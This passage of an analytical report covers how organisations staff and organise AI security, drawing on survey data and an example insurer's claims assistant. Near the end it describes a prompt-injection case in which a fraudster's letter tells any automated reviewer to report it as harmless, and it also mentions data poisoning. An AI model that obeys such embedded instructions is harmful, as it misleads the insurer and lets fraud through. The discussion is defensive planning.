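In SANS's survey, 34% had created or filled a role for an AI security specialist, and 23% had done so for an AI red-team specialist. SANS describes these as percentages of organisations that were adding roles, but 28% answered "none" to the same question, so it isn't clear which organisations the percentages cover.

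Among SANS's respondents, 55% said that filling a security post for someone with 10 to 15 years' experience took at least six months, compared with 10% for entry-level posts. Excluding organisations that had never hired at the level in question, the shares are about 62% and 11%. These figures cover all security jobs, and posts that combine security with machine learning may take longer to fill, particularly if an employer asks for ten years' experience with attacks on language models, because nobody has that much.

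Slow hiring could mean that suitable people don't exist or that employers won't pay for them. When SANS asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% of respondents named budget, 21% named time and 17% named a lack of qualified candidates. The ISC2 respondents were more evenly split, with 30% blaming skills shortages on being unable to find the right people and 29% on having no budget to hire enough staff.

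Pay and layoff figures are also evidence against a severe general shortage. In the same ISC2 study, 24% reported layoffs in security over the past year and 20% had received no pay rise. Employers desperate for security staff would usually avoid layoffs and raise pay. But these figures describe the whole profession, and pay for the few people who can secure models could still be rising quickly. One defence practitioner interviewed by Mink and colleagues estimated that a company would need three or four such experts, who would cost "millions of dollars a year" with their resources.

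Certificates don't yet help much. In 2023, Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in defending models. The 17% of ISC2's respondents who had AI qualifications by 2025 may well have earned them for using AI rather than securing it. ISC2 is now developing an AI security certificate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). A certificate is hard to design if employers disagree about what the job is, and ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says that a bank and a hospital still describe AI security jobs very differently.

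More security certificates could make hiring harder. Employers struggle to judge ability from the many that exist, so Singapore plans to start a voluntary accreditation pilot in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*. Singapore hopes to recognise skills such as noticing when somebody has manipulated an AI system and knowing how to repair it safely.

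The most useful evidence of this shortage may be whether organisations have practised for AI incidents. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* reports that 71% of organisations in its European results had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident, and only 3% had mature written procedures for one. ISACA, a professional association that also sells certificates, includes AI-written phishing and staff misuse of chatbots among the subjects for such exercises, so the share of organisations that have rehearsed an attack on their own model is probably well below 29%.

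People who can analyze incidents are also scarce outside AI. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* reports that in ISACA's worldwide survey of 1,800 people, 47% named incident response as a skill that recent graduates lacked, the largest gap on the list. It may be easier for the insurer to teach its data scientist about permissions than to find someone who can reconstruct an attack from logs.

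### Who is responsible for AI security

Skilled staff can't do much to secure a model if nobody has told them it's their job. PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk management. The most common answer was the technology function, at 29%, followed by a dedicated AI leader or team at 26% and the security function at 17%.

PwC's question covers all the risks of AI, including unfair decisions and legal trouble, so the 17% doesn't mean that security teams protect models at only one company in six. The spread of answers also doesn't prove that responsibility is unclear inside any one company, because the results could look the same if every company had named a single accountable person. The interviews by Mink and colleagues are better evidence of unclear ownership, because some interviewees worked on a model and didn't know who was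 supposed to protect it.

Each arrangement has a likely weakness. A technology department that has promised the claims assistant by spring may put off a restriction that would delay it. An AI team knows the model best but may not recognise an attack. A security team can, but it may not hear about the assistant until after its release. In ISACA's European results, 54% of respondents said that they or their team had helped develop or introduce AI, while the rest hadn't or didn't know.

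Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't automatically solve this. A third of the leaders in PwC's survey had created a role of that kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but whoever holds it may have no authority over the logs or the database.

The insurer could divide the work by decision instead of by department. The data scientist might approve changes to training data, the application security engineer might approve new permissions for the assistant, and the analyst on duty might order an emergency shutdown. The insurer could then ask several employees who is allowed to withdraw the assistant's database access at two in the morning. If they give different names, responsibility is unclear regardless of the organisation chart.

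### Training and hiring

Retraining is the most popular remedy. Besides the Linux Foundation's result, 59% of Fortinet's respondents were developing internal training or retraining to support AI, and 52% were buying it from industry suppliers. But none of the surveys tested whether trained staff detect or prevent more attacks.

The subject of the training matters too. SANS reports that 38% of organisations give comprehensive AI security training to all staff or to the security team. That figure might include lessons on what not to paste into a chatbot, which wouldn't help anyone investigate a poisoned model. Among ISC2's respondents, 35% were learning about vulnerabilities in AI and 22% were learning how to audit the security of AI systems.

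In interviews by Mink and colleagues, several participants wanted to learn more once they heard that models can be attacked. Yet some misunderstood the attacks even after hearing a definition and examples, and only a detailed discussion cleared up the confusion. An hour of slides is therefore unlikely to be enough training.

If the insurer gives an analyst four hours a week for six months, the analyst will have about 104 hours, enough to work through several attacks on a test copy of the assistant with the data scientist. Senior posts often take six months or more to fill, so the analyst could be doing useful work before a new specialist started. The difficulty is finding the time, which 60% of respondents to SANS's survey named as an obstacle to training.

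Retraining also makes the insurer dependent on the person it trained. Two-thirds of ISC2's respondents said they were likely to stay with their employer for two years. If the rest all left in that time, a company with one trained analyst would have about a one-in-three chance of losing them. With two analysts, the chance of losing both would be about 12% (0.34 × 0.34), assuming they decide independently. Stated intentions are only a rough guide to who will leave, but training a second person is still worthwhile. Training from a security supplier can make the insurer dependent on the supplier instead, because staff may learn mainly how to use its product.

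Hiring AI security specialists brings in experience that a company can't teach itself, and it makes sense for a bank or hospital with dozens of models. It is harder to justify in a small team. In SANS's survey, 42% of organisations had ten or fewer security staff, and in those organisations one full-time AI specialist would take up at least a tenth of the team.

An employer without such expertise may also be unable to judge the candidates. The insurer could give each candidate a hostile letter, the assistant's logs and two hours to explain what happened, then ask its own analyst and data scientist to assess the answers. It would probably learn more from this than from a certificate. If the new specialist does all the work alone, however, the insurer will lose the expertise when the specialist leaves.

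### Putting security people in AI teams

Mink and colleagues recommend "ML security champions", members of a machine-learning team who promote security within it. This addresses the isolation they found. A champion can ask where the training data came from before anyone fine-tunes a model on it, which is much easier than finding the poisoned invoices three years later.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to such experts. Companies that involve experts may care more about security anyway, so the experts may not explain the whole effect. Updating an app is also very different from preventing an attack on a model.

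For the insurer, this could mean that a security analyst spends one day a week with the data science team. This would cost a fifth of one salary, and both the analyst and the team would learn something. But the analyst may gradually adopt the team's priorities and start to accept risks to meet its deadlines, so someone outside the team should approve any exception to the security rules. A company with many AI teams would need either many analysts or security champions chosen from the teams themselves.

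### Relying on providers and outside services

Several practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues hoped that popular libraries and cloud platforms would include defences they could switch on. This can work very well, as when PyTorch began restricting pickle files by default and protected users who had never heard of the problem. A provider can spread the cost of a few experts over thousands of customers.

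However, a provider can't decide which of the insurer's staff may open a medical file or whether a claim deserves payment. A company that uses a provider also depends on the provider's logs, its willingness to disclose incidents and its decisions about when to change the model. The insurer runs an open-weight model on its own server, so it has no provider to call about an attack, but it can still use the defences built into its software libraries.

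With managed security services, an outside company monitors the customer's systems and often responds to alerts. In PwC's survey, 53% of security leaders put AI among their priorities for such services over the coming year. It isn't clear whether they wanted help with securing AI or a service that uses AI. PwC, which sells managed services, calls them "essential".

Organisations often use these services for reasons other than a lack of skills. Among SANS's respondents who used them, 65% wanted round-the-clock coverage and 49% wanted to save money. Fewer cited a lack of skills, at 41% in the report's text and 36% in its chart, apparently because one of the two swapped this figure with the one for lack of headcount. Round-the-clock coverage is valuable for the insurer because an attacker can submit claims at night.

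An outside analyst wouldn't know that the assistant normally opens one claimant's file per letter. Someone at the insurer would have to explain this and keep the explanation up to date. The service might also need access to letters that contain diagnoses and bank details, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. The service also has to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else. Before signing a contract, the insurer could plant a hidden instruction in a test letter and see whether the service notices it, but the insurer needs at least one employee who can design that test and understand the result.

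### AI that does part of the work

AI systems can search logs, write variations of a known attack and summarise an incident much faster than a person. In SANS's survey, 49% named less time spent on manual analysis as one of AI's main effects on security teams. Responses to a separate ISC2 survey (2026) were mixed, with 35% of respondents spending less time on hands-on work, 32% spending more and 33% seeing no change. Both surveys cover security work in general, so they don't measure how well AI helps protect other AI systems.

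The surveys also offer little evidence that AI can replace security expertise. In ISC2's survey, 62% of respondents thought AI had not reduced the need for basic security skills, and 26% thought it had. Those respondents were security professionals, who have an interest in that answer. But in PwC's survey, which included many business leaders, only 22% would let AI agents take defensive actions without human approval, and reliability was one of the main reasons for holding back.

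An AI analyst that investigates prompt injection is itself exposed to the attack, because it has to read a claimant's letter to decide whether it contains a hidden instruction. A fraudster could add a line telling any automated reviewer to report that the letter is harmless. The insurer should therefore give the AI analyst no power to close a case or change a record. PwC similarly recommends passing an agent's output through a control that the agent can't influence when the outcome has to be right every time.

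Delegating routine work to AI may also reduce the number of people who can check it later. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by investigating ordinary alerts, which AI tends to take over. SANS calls the effect on training an emerging hypothesis, a fair description because its survey doesn't track people's careers. SC Media reports AI Workforce Consortium figures showing that senior-titled roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a slow year for junior hiring could have other causes, such as tight budgets.

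The insurer can keep some of that training without giving up the time it saves. Each week, a junior analyst could investigate 20 randomly chosen letters that the AI analyst had cleared, working from the original logs before seeing the AI's explanation. The junior analyst would get regular practice, and the insurer would get a rough check on what the AI misses.
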